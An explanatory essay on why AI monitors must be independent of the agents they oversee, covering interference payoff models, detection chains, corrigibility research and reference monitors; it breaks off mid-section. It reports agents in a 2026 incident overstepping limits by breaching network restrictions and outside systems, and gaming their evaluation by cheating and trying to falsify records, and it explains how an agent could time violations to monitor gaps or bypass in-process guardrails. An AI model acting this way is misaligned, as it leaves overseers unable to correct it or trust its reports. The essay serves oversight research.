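# Monitor independence: why an overseer must be beyond the control of what it oversees

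## What it means for a monitor to be independent

Monitoring means watching a system to notice and, where possible, stop things that should not happen. A monitor is any program, device, person or institution that observes a system and reports or acts on what it finds, such as a smoke detector, a bank examiner or a program that scans an AI system's work for signs of trouble. The overseen party is whatever the monitor watches, whether a machine, a company or an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction).

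A monitor is independent when the party it oversees cannot change how it operates, what evidence it receives, how it judges that evidence or what follows from its findings, and when that party's own failures do not disable it. The overseen party interferes with the monitor whenever it does something that makes the monitor less likely to detect or stop a problem. Few real monitors are fully independent. An auditor reads ledgers that the client keeps, and a security camera often draws its power from the building it watches. Independence comes in degrees, and a monitor can be very independent in one respect but not at all in another.

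Auditors' professional codes have traditionally treated independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this is too coarse for AI agents and grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor with no financial conflicts of interest who relies on the agent's own account of what it did scores zero. NASA has long followed a similar principle. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts, because one kind of separation is not enough.

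Organisational separation can also hide a technical dependence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and test software, warns that when models certify other models, they lose the independence that makes a check informative. It adds that the organisational tests in existing standards cannot detect this loss, and advises measuring independence rather than assuming it.

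Many AI agents come with guardrails that are not independent because they run inside the agent's own process, such as output filters or a step in which the agent criticises its own work. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) classes such checks as self-regulation. An agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them, and nobody can audit, update or enforce them separately from the agent. They may still be useful, since they catch unintentional mistakes.

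Independence is also no substitute for competence. On a badly designed audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander remark, a high grade buys only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight by timing and level, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during an activity, through means such as a sandbox that confines a program, a programmed limit or a shutdown procedure. Oversight works at the level of policy and governance, after the event, or both. It finds failures, repairs their effects or changes the incentives for next time, as an audit or an accident report does. Oversight that is meant to prevent something also needs a control, because a reviewer can spot a dangerous experiment and still have no means of halting it.

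*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, counts both functions as oversight, since it takes meaningful human oversight to require real-time monitoring and the ability to override an agent. The boundary between oversight and control is not sharp in any case. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line that ends with a human quality inspector. Management can describe the inspector as an overseer who corrects the line's output, or as one component of a larger system that controls itself. Either description is defensible if management states which one it is using and what the inspector is meant to achieve.

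Monitors can prevent harm or detect it afterwards, and interfering with them has different effects in each case. Kaptein and colleagues contrast a program that checks each proposed action and can block it before the agent carries it out with one that reads the logs afterwards and can only flag what it finds. An agent that gets past the blocking check still leaves a trace for a later reviewer to find, whereas an agent that corrupts the logs removes the means by which anyone would learn of the harm. Even the blocking check works only if the agent stays inside the environment where the check operates. Kaptein and colleagues call this an assumption of the architecture and leave open whether it holds for agents that can modify themselves.

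### When silence stops being evidence

The case for independence is short.

1. A monitor matters most when the overseen party behaves badly. While the party behaves well, a working monitor and a broken one produce the same output, which is nothing.
2. A party that can influence its monitor has most to gain from doing so when it is behaving badly.
3. The monitor is then likeliest to fail in the very cases for which somebody installed it.
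4. An observer who hears no alarm cannot tell good behaviour from successful interference, so the silence is no longer evidence of good behaviour.

The argument depends on its second step, which can be disputed because a party that is able to interfere with its monitor may never do so. An honest company could mislead its auditors but doesn't, and many AI agents presumably leave their monitors alone. In such cases, a monitor's silence is still some evidence that nothing is wrong. But the observer is then relying on the party not to interfere, and an observer with good reason to trust the party that far would have had less need for a monitor.

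Interference of this kind removes alarms but does not create them, so an alarm from a compromised monitor still deserves attention. However, a month without alarms can no longer reassure the observer.

### The chain of detection

For a monitor to do any good, four things have to go right. It has to be running, the relevant evidence has to reach it, it has to judge that evidence correctly, and someone has to act on the result. The chance that misbehaviour meets with a response is the product of the four:

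P(caught) = P(monitor runs) × P(evidence reaches it) × P(it judges rightly) × P(someone acts)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and all of them refer to cases where the overseen party misbehaves. Manheim and Homewood suggest a shorter version, coverage × detection × remediation, for cases where no better measure exists.

A hypothetical monitor runs 99% of the time, receives 95% of the relevant evidence, judges 90% of it correctly, and gets a response to 95% of its correct findings. Although each figure is at least 90%, their product is about 0.80 (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), so about one act of misbehaviour in five gets no response. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, which is a good reason to find the weakest step before improving the others.

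Outsiders can fill in only parts of this calculation from published information about AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that companies claim near-complete monitoring of their internal agents, but Anthropic's figure covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI refers only to "most" deployment settings.

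Evidence can be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 public addresses whose keeper had to exclude 82 because the instrument might have read only part of them. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. A cryptographic fingerprint of a truncated page is authentic, but it covers only the part before the cut.

Both companies test their monitors' judgement with synthetic attacks, transcripts that imitate what a misbehaving agent might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many survive later filters, which can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees had independently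 flagged, which is weak reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of agent output that is monitored, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long these steps take.

The last factor may be the least well understood. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that, after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review stages. Speed matters as well as accuracy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

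All these figures are averages, which are misleading if the overseen party can choose when to misbehave. A monitor with 99% uptime is down for about 14 minutes a day, or 88 hours a year. If misbehaviour falls at random, this gap lowers the first factor by one percentage point and hardly matters. If the overseen party can create the gap or knows when it will come, and acts only then, the monitor has no chance of running at the relevant moment, so the product is zero however good the other three factors are. The uptime record still shows 99%. A party that placed only half of its misbehaviour in the gap would cut detection from 80% to about 41%. Raising uptime to 99.9% shortens the gap to about nine hours a year, which may still be enough time to misbehave.

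A monitor that receives 95% of the evidence offers little protection if the overseen party selects the missing 5%. Synthetic attacks have a similar weakness, because the tester chooses their timing and form. GovAI therefore recommends that they resemble the attacks a real model might attempt. Otherwise, the measured detection rate is a poor guide to how well the monitor would detect real attacks.

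### What to believe when nothing happens

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the absence of an alarm should change an observer's estimate of the probability of misbehaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that the observer starts with an estimate of 10%, and that the monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm.

Out of 1,000 overseen parties of this kind, 100 would misbehave, and the monitor would catch 80 of them. It would stay silent about the other 20 and about the 900 that behave well. Silence therefore lowers the observer's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour from 10% to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, a substantial gain from an imperfect monitor.

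If every misbehaving party silences its monitor, the monitor raises no alarm in any of the 1,000 cases, including the 100 that involve misbehaviour. The estimated chance of misbehaviour stays at 10%, the same as with no monitor.

In practice the observer will often be unsure whether a misbehaving party could silence the monitor. The table extends the illustration to that case. Its last column assumes that any party that misbehaves does so throughout, and that the monitor's ordinary misses are unrelated from one check to the next.

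| Chance that a misbehaving party can silence the monitor | Probability of misbehaviour after one silent check | After a long run of silent checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | Close to 0 |
| 10% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 10% | 10% |

When a monitor is independent, each check that raises no alarm further lowers the estimated probability of misconduct. Doubt about the monitor's independence limits how far that estimate can fall, however many checks pass without an alarm. An observer who thinks there is an even chance of interference learns little from the first such check and almost nothing from the next hundred. At that point, evidence that the overseen party cannot interfere with the monitor is more useful than further monitoring.

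### Accidents, interference and tampering

A monitor and the party it oversees can also fail together by accident, as when one power cut stops both a machine and its alarm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It may well happen just when the monitor is needed, because the trouble that calls for a monitor can also disable it, but nobody chooses the timing. Past records are therefore a reasonable guide to accidents but a poor one to interference, because whoever interferes adapts to the defences in place.

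Duplication works well against unrelated accidents. If two monitors each fail 1% of the time, independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. But a second monitor adds little protection against a party that can reach both, or when the two share a weakness. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) recommends using several different supervisors to assess an AI agent's proposed actions, but cautions that they may rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risk, so their agreement does not establish safety.

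Ghanem and Al-Bander try to quantify dependence in a mathematical model of a conventional internal audit, with a real audit team, a second AI agent as auditor and logs from the AI provider. In their model, the audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure follows from values they chose, not from measurements of real audits. Those values include a 90% share of common failures for an auditor from the same model family and a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds. The audit also finds nothing in half of the fault classes, a result that does not depend on those two values.

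An agent can interfere with its monitor without intending to. If it deletes log files to free up disk space, the logs are just as unavailable to someone who later needs them as if it had deleted them to hide something. The agent's motive still matters for predicting what it will do next.

A monitor is tamperproof if the overseen party cannot alter it. A weaker protection is to make it tamper-evident, which means that the overseen party might alter or stop it, but not without someone else noticing. The seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because it shows whether someone has already opened the bottle. Operating systems commonly give their logs some protection of this sort, for instance by letting programs add entries but not change old ones. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents write their logs to a plain file without comparable safeguards,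 and a malicious tool can overwrite it. The paper proposes letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and keeping the log in append-only or tamper-evident storage.

A tamper-evident record can expose only changes made after its protection begins. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, an outside witness holds a record's fingerprint, which makes any later change detectable but can't show whether the entry was false when the system first wrote it. For that, they rely on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a stated program actually ran and that outsiders can check.

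Tamper-evidence can restore much of the monitoring value lost in the Bayesian example. Suppose that every misbehaving party among the 1,000 switches off its monitor, and that well-behaved parties' monitors fail by accident in 1% of checks. An observer who notices every outage then sees 109 monitors that are off, of which 100 belong to misbehaving parties and 9 to well-behaved ones. The probability that a party whose monitor is off is misbehaving is therefore about 92%. A misbehaving party that understands this would do better to leave its monitor on and hope to be among the 20% that it misses, which returns the observer to the original 2.2%.

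The benefit disappears if nobody looks for outages or acts on them. Lu's design for AI testing addresses this by requiring the activity to stop if it can no longer be monitored adequately. The monitor sits outside the agent's control loop, collects its observations through a one-way channel and keeps its records where the agent cannot change them. When an action is irreversible, even prompt notice of tampering may come too late, so the stronger and more expensive protection is easier to justify.

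### AI agents in 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because AI agents write code and work for long stretches, often inside the companies that build and monitor them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges, and that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on one mathematical problem. They estimate from the companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished work misses many errors, and that no test before deployment can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Someone or something therefore has to watch the agent while it runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several incidents this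 year, weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment allowed agents to evade oversight and reach systems outside the company.

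## Why an overseen agent may gain by interfering with its monitor

The argument for monitor independence depends on the claim that an agent has the most to gain from interfering with its monitor when the agent is misbehaving. A simple model shows when this claim holds and how large the gain can be. The agent can be a company, an employee or an AI system, as long as it chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

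### The interference model

An agent can break a rule and gain g. With probability p the monitor detects the violation, and detection costs the agent L. The agent can also interfere with the monitor beforehand, which costs c and changes the chance of detection to q. If obeying the rule pays 0, then:

- violating under watch pays g − pL
- interfering first and then violating pays g − c − qL

An agent set on violating therefore interferes when

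(p − q)L > c

or in words, when the expected penalty it avoids is larger than the cost of interfering.

Suppose an agent gains g = 5 from a violation, loses L = 10 if caught, and is caught with probability p = 0.8. Violating has an expected value of 5 − 8 = −3, compared with 0 for obeying, so the monitor deters an agent that cannot interfere. Now suppose the agent can interfere, at a loss of c = 1. If interference cuts the chance of detection to 0.1, interfering and then violating has an expected value of 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is better than obeying. If the chance stays at 0.8, perhaps because someone else would notice the interference, the expected value is 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 and the agent obeys.

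The owner of the monitor might respond by buying a better detector. The table shows what that achieves.

| Detection under watch (p) | Detection after interference (q) | Violate under watch | Interfere, then violate | Advantage of interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | −4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 makes violating under watch less attractive. The payoff from interfering stays at 3 because it does not depend on p, so its advantage over violating under watch grows from 6 to 7.5. To deter the agent from both, the owner needs pL and c + qL to each exceed g. Here the first condition holds when p is above 0.5, and the second when q is above 0.4 or c is above 4. An owner who already detects 80% of violations should therefore spend the next pound on making interference harder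 or more visible, for example through tamper-evident design, which raises q.

Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for monitor independence. With q at 0.1, L would have to exceed 40 before the agent preferred to obey, and if interference removes all chance of detection, no penalty is large enough. An agent that knows when the monitor checks can also avoid detection without tampering, by waiting to misbehave between checks.

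The agent may also need to interfere only once. Suppose that interfering reduces its payoff by 50 instead of 1, but that the monitor then stays compromised. Each later violation gains the agent 5 − 1 = 4 on average, so it has made up the loss by the thirteenth, provided that detection does not end the series. A large one-time loss may therefore not deter an agent that runs for weeks.

### Why it takes no malice

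For an AI agent, L may be a failing score, a stopped run or an unfinished task, and is rarely a punishment in the ordinary sense. The cost c may be computing time, or any reluctance to interfere that the agent acquired in training. Neither quantity depends on the agent being hostile towards the people in charge.

An agent that never breaks a rule can also gain from interfering. Suppose the monitor wrongly accuses an obedient agent 15% of the time, with the same loss of 10, and interference would stop the false alarms. The agent then loses 1.5 on average if it obeys and leaves the monitor alone, but only 1 if it disables the monitor. People make a similar choice when they take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever they cook.

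An agent can learn to interfere with its monitor without calculating that it would gain by doing so. Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Runs in which the agent happens to weaken its evaluator may score better than others, and training then makes that behaviour more common, whether or not anything in the agent represents the evaluator as an obstacle.

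### Incentives as paths in a diagram

The interference model covers one agent with one rule to break. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general test that needs no numbers. It represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest represent other features of the world, such as a monitor's report.

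They then ask whether the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on some feature X, meaning that influencing X is a tool for getting more utility. Formally, the incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal way of acting,

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

The left side is the agent's expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the other effects of the agent's actual decision stayed the same. In the first row of the table above, the agent's best plan is to interfere and violate, which gives a utility of 3. If the agent followed that plan but the monitor worked as though there had been no interference, the utility would be −4. These values differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the monitor.

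Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility:

decision → monitor → utility

No choice of numbers can create the incentive unless such a path exists, in which case some choices will create it and others may not. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier statement of the theorem, applies it to a school example. It finds possible incentives on class attendance and a test result, but none on a student's illness, because no path from the decision to the goal passes through the illness.

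A designer can cut either of the path's two links. Cutting the link from the monitor to the agent's utility stops the monitor's findings from affecting anything the agent is trying to achieve, which sets L to 0 in the interference model. The agent gains nothing by interfering, but it now gains 5 by violating, so the monitor deters nothing. A monitor meant to deter must keep that link, so the designer has to cut the one from the agent's decision to the monitor, and independence means that this second link is absent.

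A designer can sometimes remove an agent's incentive to interfere by changing what its reward depends on. Everitt and colleagues discuss a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that shifting users' opinions earns nothing. This works only if the model predicts what users would have clicked with their original opinions. If its predictions reflect earlier manipulation, the incentive returns.

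An agent may also interfere with a monitor to gain information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) distinguishes incentives for direct control from incentives for information. In its fitness tracker example, an agent would want to change the user's physical activity for its own sake, but would want to change the tracker's firmware to get better information. Similarly, an agent that is unsure how its evaluator works may have reason to break into it just to find out.

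*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of diagram to study agents that tamper with their own reward. It distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with that function's inputs, and describes design principles that together prevent either from being a useful way for the agent to achieve its goals. The equivalents for a monitor are changing how it evaluates the agent and changing the information it receives.

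The method has limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a designer can't use it to judge which of two risky paths matters more. It is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and someone has to know the relationships to draw it. A missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another, so if the diagram omits a route to the monitor and the agent finds it, the agent has an incentive that the diagram rules out. The test also ignores side effects, such as accidental damage to a monitor.

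### The off-switch game

Some researchers have tried to design agents that would not interfere with their overseers even if they could. One approach relies on the agent's doubts about its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants what its human overseer wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch, since it takes the decision away from the human.

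Suppose that the robot thinks an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once pays 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off pays 0.
- Leaving the decision to a human who never errs pays 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human permits the good act and stops the bad one.

Deferring is better for the robot because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks. If the human errs with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, the good act goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. The payoff from deferring is then 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is greater than 2 as long as e is below 0.4.

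The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the act, because with stakes of plus and minus 10, a robot that thinks the act is probably good should defer exactly when the human is less likely to err than the robot is. The next table applies the rule to a human who errs 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to the human | Robot defers if the human's error rate is below |
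|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | never strictly better |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human. If the human never errs, deferring and acting are equally good for the robot, but any chance of human error makes bypassing the switch the better choice. The robot in the last row would lose 0.5 by deferring, so it would still defer if bypassing the switch reduced its payoff by more than 0.5. That restraint would come entirely from the switch's protection, because the robot has no uncertainty to restrain it.

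The scheme therefore weakens as a robot learns from experience, because the robot becomes more confident and defers less. In the model, this is harmless if the robot is also right more often, but dangerous if it is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which constructs cases where a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible goals leaves the robot with no reason to obey a shutdown command. The overseer most needs the switch when the robot's model of human wishes is faulty, and that same fault can lead the robot to treat the overseer's command as uninformative.

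The result also depends on the robot caring about what the human wants. An agent with a fixed goal of its own, such as a high score, learns nothing about the value of that score from the human's decision to switch it off. The interference model therefore applies to such an agent, with shutdown as part of L.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that learns by trial and error and that people sometimes interrupt. If interruptions reduce its reward, the agent could learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button that stops it. The paper looks for learning methods under which interruptions do not affect what the agent comes to prefer.

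"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains on half of all days, and on those days a person intercepts the robot outdoors and brings it back in. In a simplified version, with numbers added for illustration, the robot earns 6 for an indoor job, 10 for a completed outdoor job, and nothing for an interrupted one.

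If a robot values going outdoors by averaging what actually happens afterward, including the operator's interruptions, it arrives at a value of 5. It learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Preventing the interruptions would raise the value of going outdoors to 10, so the robot has something to gain from preventing them. Some learning methods instead value a step by the best action the robot could take next, regardless of what the operator then makes it do. A robot that learns this way values going outdoors at 10 with or without interruptions, so it has nothing to gain from preventing them.

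These two kinds of learning are called on-policy and off-policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common off-policy method, already meets their definition of safely interruptible, and that a small change makes Sarsa, an on-policy method, meet it too. The definition requires the agent's behaviour to converge on what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. The operator must sometimes refrain from interrupting so that the agent can keep learning.

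The guarantee covers only interruptions that override the agent's choice from outside. If pressing the button instead changes the environment so that the agent loses reward, an off-policy learner will learn to avoid that loss like any other. An agent that plans with a detailed model of the world may represent the button, the operator and the wire between them, and the theorem does not rule out its including them in its plans. Developers also often train language models on the runs those models produce, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning, so the result does not carry over without further work.

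Because an indifferent agent ignores interruptions when it learns, it also cannot learn from them that it was doing something wrong. It returns to the same behaviour when the operator stops intervening. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot interrupted because of rain, but an overseer who stops an agent because it was causing harm would presumably want it to learn not to do it again.

### Corrigibility

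In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues ask for more than indifference. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would ordinarily give it reasons to resist. Such an agent would not deceive or manipulate the people in charge. It would repair its safety mechanisms if they broke, or at least report the fault, and make sure any new agents it created were corrigible too.

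The difficulty appears even with a single shutdown button. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down. It then has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If its designers try to compensate by giving it 12 for being shut down, it gets 2 more than for finishing the task, so it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening somebody.

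The natural remedy is to count a shutdown as worth exactly what the agent would otherwise have expected, here 10. This approach, known as utility indifference, removes the agent's motive to prevent or provoke a shutdown, but it also removes any motive to keep the button working. If the button's wiring is in the way and leaving it intact would lower the agent's expected utility by even 0.1, the agent does better by cutting the wiring. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind, found none that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

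It is unclear how much of this applies to the AI agents of 2026. The proofs and counterexamples concern agents that maximise a single, well-defined utility, and nobody has shown that agents built on language models do so. These agents learn much of their behaviour from human writing and from training that rewards compliance, and they may accept shutdown because they have learned to. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Corrigibility also leaves open who gives the corrections, and an agent that obeys whoever controls the button is only as safe as that person.

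Li, Feng and Sun (2026) offer some experimental evidence in *Position*, where they argue that training an agent to behave well does not guarantee that people can stop or redirect it while it works. Their test set contains 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continued on a prohibited course in 63% of tasks. Adding either of two sets of safety tools reduced the figure only to 58% or 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another way to achieve the same goal.

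However, these figures are a poor measure of resistance to shutdown. Li and colleagues count several kinds of failure together, including giving harmful help, attempting a forbidden action and continuing to plan after a stop signal. They also wrote many of the tasks using techniques for tricking models into misbehaviour. The results suggest that an instruction to stop is a weak control when it is delivered as just another message, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would act to block that message.

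### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Agents at OpenAI had already cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it by the time Li and colleagues were arguing their case. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, covers what happened between May and July of that year, during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. It was the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. The agents also got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps.

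According to *Who Can Say No?*, which draws on the brief, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their shared message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* dates the intrusion at Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists monitoring among several layers that failed at once, along with network isolation, credential handling and the response.

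The interference model fits what the agents did fairly well, except that the monitor they tried to deceive did not exist. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a commentary on the case, 30% to 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to get full marks by cheating, then assumed that a scorer would read the record of their work and mark them down. They set out to learn how this scorer worked and to falsify the record. Even without this interference, their answers would have received top marks.

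So the true value of p, the chance that this scorer would catch them, was zero, but the agents acted on what they believed it to be. To predict interference, an overseer therefore has to consider what the agent believes about the monitor, which may have little to do with how the monitor works. The episode also illustrates the incentive to gain information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident independently and judged that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer and less at stealing answers. According to the Social Europe commentary, a minority of the agents refused to take part and called the plan unethical, which the model represents as a higher c.

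The agents' goals are much harder to establish, and the published accounts disagree about them. OpenAI's technical report in August, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, called the actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The panel's brief describes cheating and concealment as a goal the developers had not assigned. The Social Europe commentary calls the same events "obedience, not rebellion", because everything the agents did served their assigned task.

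The strongest evidence of intent is the agents' written reasoning. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the brief in Spanish as calling the conduct malicious because the agents' reasoning identified the actions as unauthorised, and they went ahead and tried to conceal them. That supports the claim that the agents knew the rule. It doesn't show ill will, since an agent that pursues only a high score would also hide a violation that it expected to lower that score. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produces a model's behaviour.

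The incident also does not show that the agents valued freedom from oversight for its own sake, or that they wanted to keep themselves running. Some ended their own runs to produce information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a simple drive for self-preservation. Finding out whether the agents wanted to escape oversight or to score well would require comparing them with similar agents whose scores did not depend on the evaluator. If those agents left the evaluator alone, the wish to score well would be the more likely explanation. The incident includes no such comparison. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel declines to predict a severe loss of control but warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

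Other critics think the debate about the agents' motives is a distraction. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators that talk of rogue agents could give the company a defence by drawing attention away from management's decisions. The panel's press release partly supports their view, since it names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The causal diagram also supports part of their case. Whatever the agents' motives, they could affect their evaluation only because a path to it was open, and the company was responsible for closing that path.

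## Putting the check where the agent cannot skip it or switch it off

An agent cannot interfere with a monitor it cannot reach. Engineers worked on such monitors long before AI agents existed, because people who share a computer may also try to get around its rules. By the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified information on the same machines and let people with different security clearances use them at the same time. Many of these people would run their own programs, and a malicious user could write one that took over the operating system, and with it every safeguard on the machine.

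### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer to this problem. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what each user may do. If a user may read a payroll file but not change it, the monitor blocks any program working for that user from writing to the file.

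Anderson requires three things of the check:

- It is tamperproof.
- It always runs. This is complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the check, with no path around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A check's approvals can't be trusted if a program can alter the check. Programs that run without the check are unconstrained, so Anderson concludes that they have become part of the security system and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify. A check that is too big to verify may work, but nobody can justify saying that it does.

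Testing a system by attacking it cannot replace verifying it. "Tiger teams" were already attacking systems this way in 1972, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson points out that even if a team failed to break in, its sponsors would still not know whether the system was secure.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the period. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But this check did not always run, because a program had to ask the operating system to read a file for it, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. The operating system itself did not qualify as the check either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify, and several attackers had already broken through it. Anderson thought every other commercial system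 was open to similar criticism.

Even a check that meets all three requirements protects only part of a system. Anderson assumes that the computer knows who each user is, that nobody can get at the hardware or the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Irvine explains in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept does not address whether the policy being enforced is appropriate. She also places some problems outside it, such as inference, where someone works out a secret by combining facts that they are allowed to see.

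### One email, checked in two places

Suppose a customer-support agent wants to email a spreadsheet to an outside address, and its company forbids sending customer data to outsiders. The company could put the check inside the agent's own program:

1. The language model produces a request to send the email, with an address, a text and an attachment.
2. The agent's program passes the request to a checking function.
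3. The function compares the request with the company's rules and answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the program logs in to the mail server with a stored password and sends the email.

Nothing forces step 2 to happen before step 4. The program that contains the check also holds the password, so other code that the agent runs in that program can also send email. The rules may be in a file that the agent can edit. Like other guardrails of this kind, the check can catch only honest mistakes.

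A rule in the agent's written instructions, such as "never email customer data", is weaker still. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI agents' defences meet Anderson's requirements and found that rules of this kind meet none of them. The model reads the rule alongside web pages and files that may contradict it, nothing makes the model apply the rule to every action, and nobody can test the model's response to every possible input. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that a real defence has to be a reference monitor outside the model.

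With the check outside the agent's process, the same email takes a different route:

1. The agent's program has no mail password, and its only network connection leads to a separate program, the gate, which runs on another machine or under another account.
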